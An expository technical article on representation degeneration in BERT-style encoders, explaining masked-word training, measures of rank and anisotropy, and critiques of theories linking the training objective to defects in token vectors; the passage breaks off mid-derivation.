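# Representation degeneration in BERT-style language models

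## Masked-word pre-training and four meanings of degeneration

BERT is a neural network that turns text into vectors, lists of numbers that other software can compare, sort or classify. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained it at Google on about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books. In this first stage, called pre-training, they hid some of the words and had the network predict them from the rest. They then adjusted the network to eleven language tasks, including question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it beat earlier systems on all eleven. Many later models use the same fill-in-the-blank training and are called "BERT-style encoders". An encoder returns one vector for every word it receives, whereas a decoder such as GPT produces new text one word at a time.

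Chatbots use decoders, but many of the systems around them still use encoders. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, call encoders the workhorse of production language processing. Encoders classify texts, pick out names, re-rank search results and supply the vectors for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before a language model writes an answer. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, add that encoders filter the training data of large models and score answers during reinforcement learning. Developers choose encoders partly to save computation, since a search system runs its encoder on every document and every query. Encoders are also more accurate on some tasks. The Ettin project trained encoders and decoders of matching shape on the same data, and according to *NeoMME* (2026) the encoders did better on classification and retrieval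 and the decoders on generation. A cross-encoder reads a query and a document together and returns a relevance score. *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders* (2026) compares only encoders for this task, on similar grounds.

How well these systems work depends on the quality of their vectors. Since 2019, researchers have reported that BERT-style vectors are poorer than they could be, describing what they found as degeneration, collapse, deficiency, anisotropy or over-smoothing. These terms cover at least four different findings. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how an encoder computes a vector, how masked-word training shapes it, and what the usual measurements detect.

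### From words to contextual vectors

BERT first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Each entry has its own row in a table, with 768 numbers per row in the base-size model. This row is the token's static embedding. It is static because "bank" has the same row in "the bank was muddy" and "the bank was closed". BERT adds two vectors to this embedding, one for the token's position and one for which of two input texts the token belongs to, and passes the sum to the first layer.

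Twelve transformer layers then revise the vectors one after another, and each layer has two parts. Attention carries information between tokens. Using learned matrices, the layer computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$ for every token. The weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$ is

$$\alpha_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

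where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The attention output for token $t$ is the weighted sum $\sum_s \alpha_{t,s} v_s$. If "bank" gives "muddy" a weight of 0.6, then most of the weight in its attention output falls on the value vector of "muddy". The base-size model runs twelve such computations side by side, each in 64 dimensions, and joins the results through one more learned matrix. The weights range over the whole sentence, to the right as well as to the left. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, point to this as the main architectural difference from decoders, which block attention to the words that follow.

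The other part of the layer is a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to expand it to 3,072 dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to reduce the result to 768 dimensions. Without the nonlinear function, the network would do little more than take weighted sums of its inputs.

A residual connection adds each part's input to its output. Layer normalization then subtracts the mean of the resulting vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned gains and adds learned biases.

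Because every step adds to what was there before, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, could write the final vector of a token exactly as a sum of four terms:

$$h_t = i_t + a_t + f_t + c_t$$

In this sum, $i_t$ is the input embedding after all the rescaling, $a_t$ collects the attention outputs of all layers, $f_t$ collects the feed-forward outputs, and $c_t$ collects the biases. Mickus and colleagues, who use slightly different letters, warn that the terms are not independent, since the rescaling factors depend on everything computed earlier. Still, the sum shows that every output vector contains a rescaled copy of its token's static embedding. How much the other terms contribute remains an open question.

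A token's contextual representation, or hidden state, is the vector a layer outputs for that token in a particular sentence. After twelve layers, "bank" has different vectors in the sentence about a muddy bank and the sentence about a closed one. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of early research on BERT, cites evidence that such vectors form clusters that match word senses, which static embeddings cannot do.

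### Learning from hidden words

Masked language modeling, or MLM, is the technical name for the fill-in-the-blank training. Hide "bank", and the network receives "the MASK was muddy", where MASK stands for a special vocabulary entry with a static embedding of its own. At the start, the vector at the second position holds nothing about the missing word except where it stood. Attention brings in information from "the", "was" and "muddy". Let $h_i$ be the vector that leaves the last layer at that position. The model scores every vocabulary word $w$ by the dot product of its embedding $e_w$ with $h_i$, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A softmax over the vocabulary $V$ turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the right word:

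$$p(w \mid \hat{x}) = \frac{\exp(e_w \cdot h_i)}{\sum_{w' \in V} \exp(e_{w'} \cdot h_i)}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \hat{x})$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the sentence with some words hidden, $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$, and $M$ is the set of positions chosen for prediction. With a vocabulary of three words and scores of 2 for "bank", 1 for "road" and −1 for "soup", the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If the hidden word is "bank", the loss is 0.35. Training adjusts all the weights, including the embeddings, to lower the loss.

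The $e_w$ in the formula is the same row that the model looks up when $w$ appears in the input, an arrangement called weight tying. *SenseBERT* (2019) writes it as multiplication by the transpose of the input table. The formula leaves out part of BERT's output stage, which Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) describe in full in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*. There, $h_i$ first passes through another learned matrix, a nonlinear function and a layer normalization, and each word also gets its own bias. With tied weights, training therefore pushes the transformed vector towards the embedding of the correct word, while $h_i$ itself can lie elsewhere in the space. Not all models tie these weights, and Park and colleagues analyze encoders whose input table and output matrix have developed quite different shapes.

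Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens in each sequence for prediction. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with the mask symbol and 10% with a random word, and left the other 10% unchanged. They used this mixture because the mask symbol appears throughout pre-training but not in the texts that people later give the model. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, note that later experiments found the mixture unnecessary, and that replacing every chosen token with the mask symbol works well. The masking rate also varies. Shtopko and colleagues put the usual range for MLM at 15 to 30%, and Park and colleagues tested rates from 3% to 50%.

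Out of 1,000 tokens, BERT's recipe selects 150 for prediction. Of these, 120 become mask symbols, 15 become random words and 15 stay unchanged. The other 850 contribute no term to the loss, but they still influence it because the selected positions draw on their vectors through attention. Corrections therefore reach the lower layers at unselected tokens such as "muddy" and "was". However, the last-layer vector of an unselected token feeds into no word score, so no prediction error flows back through it.

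In one partial exception, BERT placed a special classification symbol in front of every input and trained that symbol's final vector to tell whether the second of two texts really followed the first. Devlin and colleagues cautioned that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a particular task. RoBERTa, an influential successor, dropped the next-sentence task.

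Applications of encoders use the vectors that the pre-training loss does not train directly. Their input texts contain only real tokens, meaning tokens other than the mask symbol. A search system often averages the final vectors of all real tokens in a document into one vector, while a system that finds names in text uses each token's vector separately. Fine-tuning does train these vectors directly, but it starts from the pre-trained model. According to several theories, leaving these vectors out of the pre-training loss causes defects in them. What the defects would look like depends on how they are measured.

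### Measuring a set of vectors

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, it is 1. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are perpendicular, it is 0.

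Singular values describe how far a set of vectors extends in different directions. When the vectors are the rows of a matrix, the square of the largest singular value is the sum of their squared coordinates along the direction where that sum is largest. The square of the next singular value is the largest such sum among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. For the four vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the squared coordinates add up to 18 along the horizontal axis and 2 along the vertical axis, so the singular values are √18 and √2.

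The rank of a matrix is the number of nonzero singular values, which is 2 in this example. On real data the plain rank is of little use, because numerical noise gives almost any large matrix full rank. Meng and colleagues therefore use an effective rank, the smallest number of singular values whose squares make up at least 90% of the total. In the example, the largest squared singular value is 18 out of a total of 20, exactly 90%, so the effective rank is 1. Stretching the vertical pair to (0, 3) and (0, −3) makes the two squares equal and raises the effective rank to 2. Park and colleagues use a different quantity with the same name, from Roy and Vetterli, which divides each singular value by the sum of all of them, computes the entropy of the resulting shares and exponentiates it. For the original four vectors the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 1.75, compared with 1 under the 90%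 rule. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

Vectors are isotropic if they spread evenly over all directions and anisotropic if they favor some. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measures anisotropy by the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words, which is 0 for perfectly isotropic vectors and approaches 1 as the vectors crowd into a narrow cone. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are isotropic, and the average cosine between two of them drawn at random with replacement is 0.

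Adding 10 to the first coordinate of each point gives (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1). The average cosine rises to 0.995, although the distances between the points stay the same. Whether this set is anisotropic depends on the definition. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) reports both average cosine and IsoScore, a measure by Rudman and colleagues of how evenly the variance around the mean is spread over the dimensions. IsoScore ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 for the four points both before and after the shift.

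The shift also lowers the effective rank under the 90% rule from 2 to 1, because the squared singular values become 402 and 2. Subtracting the mean vector first (centering) restores the value to 2. A low effective rank on uncentered vectors can therefore mean that the vectors use few dimensions, or only that they share a large common offset. Meng and colleagues' formula applies to the uncentered matrix.

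Other measures apply to a single word or a single sentence. Ethayarajh's self-similarity is the average cosine between the vectors of the same word in different sentences, and it equals 1 if the word's vector is the same in every context. Maximum explainable variance is computed from the same vectors, as the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. If the squared values are 8, 1 and 1, the result is 0.8. It is an upper limit on how well a single fixed vector could replace the word's vectors in all contexts. In *Alleviating Over-smoothing for Unsupervised Sentence Representation*, Chen, Shou and colleagues (2023) measure similarity within a sentence by the average cosine over all pairs of its tokens. For example, three tokens with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have pairwise cosines of 0, 0.71 and 0.71, which average 0.47.

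All of these cosine measures need a baseline. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word with a self-similarity of 0.95, which suggests that its vectors barely change with context. But if random words in the same model have an average cosine of 0.99, the conclusion reverses, because occurrences of the same word are less alike than unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the random-word average from each measurement.

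The last tool is a linear fit, which tests how far one set of vectors determines another. We fit a matrix $A$ and an offset $b$ so that $e_x A + b$ is as close as possible to the contextual vector of token $x$, then compute R², the share of the variance that the fit reproduces. If the contextual vectors have a total variance of 50 and the errors of the fit have a total variance of 5, R² is $1 - 5/50 = 0.9$.

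### Four claims under one name

The strongest claim in the literature is that contextual vectors become a nearly linear function of the static embeddings, $h_t \approx e_{x_t} A + b$. If so, twelve layers of attention would add almost no information from context. "Bank" would get nearly the same vector beside "muddy" as beside "closed", and a search engine could do about as well by summing static embeddings. The right test is the R² of a linear fit from static to contextual vectors, together with self-similarity after subtracting the baseline.

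Rank deficiency means that the vectors occupy only part of the available space. Meng and colleagues argue that an encoder uses some of its dimensions only for mask symbols, so those dimensions go unused when the input is ordinary text. Vectors with this problem can still depend strongly on context. Effective rank is the natural measure of rank deficiency.

The narrow cone has been called degeneration the longest. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) credits Gao and colleagues with coining "representation degeneration problem" in 2019 to describe a rise in the overall cosine similarity between token embeddings. Also in 2019, Ethayarajh found cones in the contextual vectors of BERT and two other models. In a cone, every pair of words has a high cosine similarity, so the differences that a search engine must rank by are small. Meyer and Buys use degeneration more broadly, for any failure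 of the vectors to use the full capacity of the space, which includes both the cone and rank deficiency.

Token uniformity, or over-smoothing, concerns the tokens of a single sentence. *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph* (2022) reports that token vectors start out different and become similar in the last layers. *Addressing Token Uniformity in Transformers via Singular Value Transformation* (2022) links the effect to singular values that become more unequal with depth. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) shows an extreme case in T-JEPA, a model with a different training objective. On a two-dimensional map, all of T-JEPA's tokens for a sentence fall at almost a single point, while BERT's tokens keep distinct positions. T-JEPA scored at chance level on a test of whether one sentence implies another.

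Chen and colleagues distinguish uniformity from anisotropy. Anisotropy makes all pairs of sentences in a collection score about alike, whereas over-smoothing makes the tokens within one sentence alike. The other defects can also occur separately, as the table shows with four artificial sets of vectors in 768 dimensions, each of which has one defect and not the other three. Vectors spread evenly over all 768 dimensions have an effective rank of about 690, because it takes 90% of the dimensions to account for 90% of the variance.

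| Artificial set of vectors | R² from static embeddings | Effective rank, centered | Average cosine of random words | Extra cosine within a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread static embeddings times an invertible matrix that only rotates them | 1 | about 690 | 0 | 0 |
| Context-dependent vectors, evenly spread inside a 100-dimensional subspace | low | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Context-dependent, evenly spread vectors plus one large constant vector | low | about 690 | near 1 | 0 |
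| One shared vector for all tokens of a sentence, evenly spread across sentences | low | about 690 | 0 | near 1 |

The top row matters most for reading the literature because it shows that a high effective rank is no evidence against near-linear collapse. An encoder that only rotated its embedding table would pass every test of rank and isotropy, yet its vectors would carry no information about context. The row below shows that a low effective rank is not evidence for near-linear collapse either. The third row shows that centering can repair a cone without adding to what the vectors encode, because subtracting a constant removes the offset but leaves every difference between words unchanged.

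The defects can still occur together, and sometimes one leads to another. A linear map cannot produce more dimensions than it receives, so a near-linear encoder's output will lack dimensions if its embedding table does. Some modern encoders have such a table by design. To save parameters, Shtopko and colleagues store each static embedding as 128 numbers and project it up to the model's 384 dimensions. If the output vectors of such a model collapsed to a linear map of the table, they could span at most 128 of the 384 dimensions, so near-linear collapse and rank deficiency would appear together.

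## Why the objective could weaken ordinary tokens

Masked-word training gives the last-layer vectors of real tokens almost no direct training. These vectors could therefore develop defects, but this alone does not show that they do. Three theoretical arguments each try to derive a particular defect from the loss, using a simplified model of the network.

### Dimensions set aside for the mask symbol

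Meng and colleagues began by running a 12-layer RoBERTa-base model twice on the same 5 million tokens from the validation part of its pre-training corpus. In the first run they replaced 15% of the tokens with mask symbols, as in pre-training, and collected the vectors of real tokens and mask symbols together at each layer. In the second run they masked nothing. In almost every layer the 90% effective rank was lower without mask symbols, and the gap was larger in the deeper layers. The effective rank of the mask vectors alone increased with depth. BERT's original masking mixture gave a similar gap.

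Meng and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the model reserves dimensions for mask symbols, and they doubt that fine-tuning can repair the problem. Fine-tuning would have to either leave those dimensions unused or train them from scratch on the task's own dataset, which is usually small, and so risk overfitting.

RoBERTa's gap in effective rank shows that mask symbols rely on some directions more heavily than real tokens do, but not that only mask symbols use those directions. Suppose that 1,000 real tokens have vectors of length 1 in ten dimensions, with squared coordinates that add up to 115 along each of the first eight directions and 40 along each of the last two. The effective rank is 8, since eight directions hold 920 of the total 1,000. If mask symbols replace 150 of the tokens and their vectors lie evenly in the last two directions, the sums become about 98 along each of the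 first eight directions and 109 along each of the last two, and the effective rank rises to 9. The gap appears even though real tokens use all ten directions.

To explain the gap, Meng and colleagues prove a lemma and a theorem. The lemma is that mask vectors enter the network with low rank and must leave it with high rank. Take the output end first. Let the rows of $H_M^L$ be the mask vectors after the last layer $L$, and the rows of $E$ the embeddings of all vocabulary words. The model's scores are the product of the two. A softmax gives the same probabilities if one constant is added to every score in a row, so a well-trained model satisfies

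$$H_M^L E^\top \approx T + c\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $T$ holds the logarithms of the true word probabilities at each masked position and $c$ holds the constants. Earlier work by Yang and colleagues (2018) found that $T$ has very high rank for natural language, because contexts differ in too many ways to reduce to a few basic patterns. A product of two matrices cannot have a higher rank than either factor. Both the mask vectors and the embeddings must therefore have high rank.

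At the input, every mask vector is the sum of the same mask embedding and a position vector:

$$H_M^0 = \mathbf{1}e_{\mathrm{MASK}}^\top + P$$

The first term has rank 1, so the rank of the mask vectors depends mainly on the rank of the position matrix $P$. Meng and colleagues rely on studies which found that position vectors and word embeddings occupy separate subspaces. If so, the two have to share the 768 dimensions. For example, if word embeddings take up 700 of them, at most 68 are left for positions, and the mask vectors start with a rank of at most 69. Intuitively, a mask symbol's vector contains no information about its sentence at first, and it becomes more varied as it gathers context.

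The theorem is that at some layer the mask vectors must leave the span of the real-token vectors, meaning the set of all weighted sums of those vectors. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. Suppose that the mask vectors stay inside the span at every layer. Let $R$ be the difference between the real-token vectors and the single shared vector that comes closest to all of them, so that $R$ is zero when all real tokens have identical vectors. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average. When the vectors are already similar, averaging leaves only small differences. The attention weights also become nearly the same for every token, because the layer computes them from products of those similar vectors, and so every token receives nearly the same average. Together the two effects give a cubic bound:

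$$\lVert R^{l}\rVert \le 4\epsilon\,\lVert R^{l-1}\rVert^{3}$$

$\epsilon$ grows with the layer's weight matrices and with the coefficients that express mask vectors as sums of real-token vectors. If $4\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the initial size of $R$ is 1, the bound falls to 0.5, 0.06 and 0.0001 over three layers. The real-token vectors become almost identical, so their matrix is nearly rank one. The mask vectors lie in the same span, so they collapse too. But the lemma requires them to reach a high rank, so the assumption must fail at some layer.

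### What the proof leaves out

The bound forces a collapse only if $\epsilon$ is small enough. With $4\epsilon$ equal to 2, the same calculation gives 2, then 16, then 8,192, so the bound constrains nothing. Meng and colleagues put no such condition into their theorem, although the proof they extend has one. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) showed that a network made only of attention layers drives all its tokens towards one vector. Their guarantee holds when $4\beta H < \sqrt{d}$, where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the size of the query vectors and $\beta$ a bound on the product of two weight-matrix norms. For BERT-base, with 12 heads of 64 dimensions, $\beta$ would have to be below 1/6. But collapse was common well outside the guaranteed range in their experiments, so the missing condition may matter little in practice.

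Leaving out residual (skip) connections matters more. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers neither these nor the feed-forward networks, but say that in practice the two do not prevent the deficiency. Dong and colleagues, however, found that skip connections do prevent the collapse on which the contradiction rests. They rewrote the network's output as a sum over paths, where each path either goes through an attention head or skips ahead at each layer. One path skips every layer and delivers the input unchanged, so the differences between tokens can survive at any depth. For example, a network whose value matrices are all zero returns its input.

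Dong and colleagues also tested BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, before and after training, on 32 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the skip connections, the token vectors of all three models converged rapidly. The feed-forward networks did not seem to slow this convergence, but the researchers caution against concluding much from that, because removing the skip connections from a trained model gives its feed-forward networks inputs unlike those in training.

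With skip connections, the assumption that Meng and colleagues set out to refute is no longer absurd, because attention can add a different weighted sum of real-token vectors to each mask vector. The mask vectors then gain rank while staying in the span of the real tokens. The theorem therefore describes a mechanism that could operate in BERT, but only measurement can show whether it does.

Skip connections do not fully prevent rank collapse either. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) measured the effective rank of the matrix that describes how each output responds to each input in stacks of feed-forward blocks with random initial weights. How much rank survived depended on the size of what each block adds relative to what the skip connection carries. If normalization comes after the addition, as in the original transformer and in BERT, this ratio stays constant with depth and the rank collapses.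 If it comes before the block, the ratio falls with depth and the rank levels off. These results suggest that BERT's arrangement is the more vulnerable of the two. They cannot show that mask symbols take dimensions from real tokens, because the networks had no attention layers and the main measurements were made before any training.

Other premises are easier to repair or less important. The claim that positions and words use separate subspaces cannot hold exactly, because an embedding table with full rank would leave no dimensions for positions. But the lemma does not need this claim, because BERT has only 512 positions and $P$ therefore has a rank of at most 512. Many newer encoders, including those of Park and colleagues, encode positions by rotating the query and key vectors inside attention instead of adding a position vector to the input. Their mask symbols all start with the same vector,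 so the initial rank is exactly 1.

The lemma assumes that the output scores are a plain product, but BERT first passes each vector through another matrix and a nonlinear function. Because a nonlinear function can raise the rank, the high-rank requirement strictly applies only to the transformed vectors.

The theorem also proves less than its name, rank deficiency, suggests. It concerns exact rank, but the collapse in the proof is only approximate. After any finite number of layers the vectors still differ slightly, which is enough for full exact rank. The theorem shows only that, in some layer, the mask vectors have at least one direction that the ordinary token vectors lack. It leaves open how many such directions there are and whether the last layer is affected.

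Later measurements are mixed. The gap closed when Meng and colleagues trained an encoder, MAE-LM, that never receives mask symbols, which supports the mechanism. But in the 150-million-parameter encoders trained by Park and colleagues, the effective rank of the averaged text vectors tended to rise with the masking rate. This counts against a simple picture in which mask symbols and real tokens compete for a fixed space, since one might then expect heavier masking to crowd out real tokens more. It is not a refutation, because Park and colleagues used the entropy-based definition of effective rank and averaged over tokens, and the theorem makes no prediction about masking rates.

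*Less is More* (2025) compares real and masked tokens by local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a vector's closest neighbors lie. It uses TwoNN, which estimates this number from the distances to the two nearest neighbors. For last-layer vectors from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues, the median was near 7 for real tokens, and masked tokens had a similar distribution. Similar local dimensions are compatible with the gap in effective rank in RoBERTa, because local dimension can be small when effective rank is large, as with points on a curve that winds through all 768 dimensions.

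### Static embeddings as targets

A different line of reasoning concerns what the loss pulls the vectors towards. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Representation Learning beyond Masked Language Modeling*, split the loss at a masked position into two terms. With $m$ for the final vector at that position and $e_x$ for the embedding of the hidden word $x$, the loss is

$$-\log p(x) = -\,m\cdot e_x + \log\sum_{w\in V}\exp(m\cdot e_w)$$

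Lowering the first term aligns $m$ with the static embedding of the hidden word. Lowering the second pushes $m$ away from the embeddings of the other words, most strongly from those with high scores. Fu and colleagues say this also spreads the embeddings over the space. They call the static embeddings "anchors" and expect two problems. First, the contextual vectors can only be as good as the anchors, which are random when training starts. Second, a sentence usually has several hidden words, each with its own anchor. If "bank" and "muddy" are both hidden, the visible words have to support predictions that point in two directions. Fu and colleagues argue that this splits the vectors of a sentence into separate clusters and neglects the meaning of the sentence as a whole.

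To test this, they trained a BERT-small model, with 4 layers and 512 dimensions, on the masked-word loss alone for 250,000 steps. They tracked the cosine similarity between the static embeddings of words that people had judged to be related, such as "bank" and "money". They also tracked a "contextual score", the average cosine similarity between contextual vectors from the same text minus the average between vectors from different texts.

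At first, the similarity of related embeddings fell as the random vectors moved apart, and the contextual score did not rise. Vectors from the same text became more alike than vectors from different texts only once the embeddings of related words drew closer, between about 5,000 and 10,000 steps. After about 8,000 steps, the similarity of related embeddings began to fall again, and the contextual score also fell. Fu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model was by then learning the specific meanings of related words and moving their embeddings apart, and that the contextual vectors followed.

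They then trained two more small models with frozen embedding tables, one filled with random vectors and the other taken from a normally trained model at step 250,000. With the random table, vectors from different texts remained almost as similar as vectors from the same text. With the trained table, the model could distinguish texts after about 4,000 steps. Good static embeddings therefore speed up the learning of context. But because the weights are tied, freezing the table affects both input and output. The random table provided neither useful targets nor inputs in which related words look alike, so the experiment cannot separate the anchor effect from the effect of poor inputs.

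The late fall in the contextual score is harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues regard it as a loss of global information, but the score measures how much more similar tokens are within a text than across texts, and over-smoothing increases this difference. Chen and colleagues treat high similarity within a sentence as a defect, so by their standard the falling score would be an improvement. T-JEPA's tokens nearly coincide, so it would get a high contextual score even though it performs at chance on inference.

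Results on language tasks also show no sign of damage. Fu and colleagues took checkpoints of a base-size model from ordinary masked-word training and fine-tuned them on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The average validation score was 77.7 for the checkpoint at 100,000 steps, 79.2 at 250,000 and 80.9 at 500,000. If the base-size model follows the same curve as the small one, its GLUE score kept improving long after its contextual score had started to fall.

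If the alignment term pulls the last layer towards the static embeddings, information about particular words should become stronger near the top of the network, and this prediction has independent support. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, traced the information in token vectors from layer to layer for several training objectives. Under masked-word training, the vectors first took in context and partly lost the identity of their own token, then recovered it in the top layers. Vectors that were a fixed function of the static embeddings would not lose this identity along the way. The recovery is compatible with a close tie between the last layer and the static embeddings, but it does not show that the tie is linear or that context has disappeared.

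### One attention layer as a word2vec model

The third argument starts from word2vec, the family of methods that produced static word vectors before BERT. One of its models, the continuous bag of words (CBOW), predicts a word from the average of its neighbors' vectors. Each vocabulary word has a context vector $c$, used when it appears as a neighbor, and a center vector $w$, used when it is the word to be predicted. The score of a candidate word is the average dot product of its center vector with the neighbors' context vectors. The score is therefore linear in the context vectors and ignores word order.

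Wibisono and Wang (2023), in *Bidirectional Attention as a Mixture of Continuous Word Experts*, proved that an attention model with one layer and one head, trained to fill in masked words, has the same loss as a CBOW model with flexible weights. For a mask symbol at position $m$, the score of word $k$ is

$$F_k = \sum_j \pi_j\left[w_k\cdot(c_{x_j}+p_j) + g_k + D_{k,m}\right]$$

where $p_j$ is the vector of position $j$, and $g_k$ and $D_{k,m}$ are constants for the candidate word and the masked position. The weights are

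$$\pi_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(c_{x_j}+p_j)^\top W\,(c_{\mathrm{MASK}}+p_m)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The proof multiplies out the network's matrices. The skip connection contributes the mask symbol's embedding and position, which are the same for every hidden word at that position, so they become the constants $g$ and $D$. The rest is a weighted sum of context embeddings, and the value, output and scoring matrices combine into the center vectors $w_k$. The result is a mixture of experts, a model that adds up the predictions of several simple predictors in varying proportions. Each token in the sentence is an expert that scores every vocabulary word.

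Suppose that in "the MASK was muddy", the word "muddy" gives "bank" a score of 3, while "the" and "was" give it 0. If we ignore the constants and the mask symbol's own contribution, CBOW averages the three scores to get 1, while an attention layer with a weight of 0.8 on "muddy" gets 2.4.

The equivalence also shows that in a single layer, a token's weight before the softmax depends only on that token, its position and the masked position. In "the ground was not dry but MASK", the word "not" can therefore reduce the weight on "dry", but it cannot reverse the effect of "dry" on the prediction. Any other interaction between the two words has to come from elsewhere in the network.

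Two analyses that borrow from statistical physics link the order of the interactions a transformer can learn to its number of layers. According to *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model* (2023), a single attention layer that treats positions and embeddings separately learns a Potts model, in which the elements of a sequence interact in pairs. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) uses factored attention, a simplified form whose weights do not depend on the input tokens. One such layer, trained on masked tokens, recovers the pairwise interactions exactly. A second layer adds interactions among three tokens, and further layers add higher orders.

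Wibisono and Wang extend their result to larger models. With several attention heads, the model becomes a sum of mixtures, and with several layers it becomes a deep CBOW model whose weights come from further mixtures. They note as a limitation that both versions use linear layers where BERT has nonlinear feed-forward networks. In a deep model, the weights in the upper layers also depend on vectors that already combine several tokens. The model is linear in the embeddings only if the weights are held fixed, but they change with every sentence.

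Even with one layer, attention models do not necessarily learn vectors with the familiar properties of word2vec. Arithmetic on static vectors can often solve analogies. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies near "queen". Wibisono and Wang show that attention models need much stronger conditions for this than CBOW does. In their test, BERT's static embeddings solved 64% of the analogies about people and places, compared with 76% for GloVe, an older method for static vectors. On grammatical analogies, BERT solved 75% and GloVe 69%.

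The word2vec comparison may fit better when most of the text is hidden. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) proposes that a model trained with 80% masking resembles a powerful skip-gram model, the variant of word2vec that predicts a word's neighbors from that word alone. The masked model still has more context, since it sees about 26 tokens and their positions in a sequence of 128. On tests of linguistic knowledge, it kept on average 90% of the accuracy of a model trained with 15% masking, so training that was closer to word2vec's still produced an encoder with much of the same knowledge.

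### Which defects the arguments predict

Because of the skip connections, Meng and colleagues' argument implies only that rank deficiency in real tokens is possible. It does not imply that real-token vectors are a function of their static embeddings. Token uniformity appears in the proof only as a consequence of an assumption that is then rejected.

Fu and colleagues' account comes closest to the strong claim, since it ties the last layer to the static table. However, the tie applies at masked positions, where the target is the embedding of a word that the model has to predict from context. Only the 15 tokens in every 1,000 that are scored but left unchanged can pull a real token's vector towards its own embedding. Even for these, copying the input is a poor strategy, because another 15 scored tokens are random replacements and the model has to use context to tell the two apart.

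Fu and colleagues trained one model to predict the 85% of tokens that remained visible as well as the masked ones, which rewards copying. It gained no significant advantage on GLUE, and its scores started to drop after 150,000 steps. They did not measure how close its vectors came to a linear function of the embeddings. Their small model moved away from token uniformity late in training.

The CBOW equivalence predicts none of the four defects for BERT. At a masked position, the output depends entirely on other words and on positions, which is the opposite of a fixed function of the input word. The same algebra applied to a real token $t$ in a one-layer linear model gives, with positions left aside,

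$$h_t = e_{x_t}M + \sum_s \alpha_{t,s}\,e_{x_s}V$$

for some matrices $M$ and $V$. The first term is the linear map of the strong claim, and the second carries the context. If the two terms were uncorrelated and had equal variance, and the second were unrelated to the token's own embedding, a linear fit from that embedding would reach an R² of 0.5. Near-linear collapse follows only if the second term is small or hardly varies between sentences.

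None of the three arguments establishes that premise, and the training objective gives some reason to doubt it. Attention and feed-forward layers use the same weights for masked and real tokens, and they must contribute a great deal at masked positions because the mask embedding is the same for every hidden word. Real tokens also help predict their neighbors, so training favors representations that pass on context gathered in lower layers. The rare-word argument of Gao and colleagues gives a separate explanation for the narrow cone. The size of the context term at real tokens has to be measured in trained models.

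## How much of a BERT vector is a linear function of word embeddings

Theories of degeneration leave open how much context adds to the last-layer vector of a real token. The strong claim is that context adds almost nothing, because the vector is nearly a linear function of the token's own static embedding. "Linear" can also mean that the vector depends linearly on the embeddings of all the words in the sentence, which is a weaker claim. Evidence for the weaker claim often does not support the strong one.

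### Linear in one word or in the whole sentence

The strong claim, $h_t \approx e_{x_t}A + b$, involves only the token's own embedding. The weaker relation adds the other words:

$$h_t \approx b + \sum_k e_{x_{t+k}}B_k$$

The index $k$ counts places from the token, so $B_0$ multiplies the token's own embedding, $B_1$ the next token's and $B_{-1}$ the previous token's. Under the weaker relation, "bank" gets different vectors in "the bank was muddy" and "the bank was closed", because $B_2$ multiplies the embeddings of "muddy" and "closed". But the difference between the two vectors is $(e_{\text{muddy}} - e_{\text{closed}})B_2$, which does not depend on "bank", so replacing "bank" with "road" in both sentences would leave the difference unchanged. "Muddy" adds the same vector, $e_{\text{muddy}}B_2$, to any word two places before it, so it cannot select the riverside meaning of "bank".

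For search engines that average token vectors, the two relations have almost the same consequence. Averaging the weaker relation over a document gives, apart from small effects at the two ends,

$$\bar h \approx b + \bar e\sum_k B_k$$

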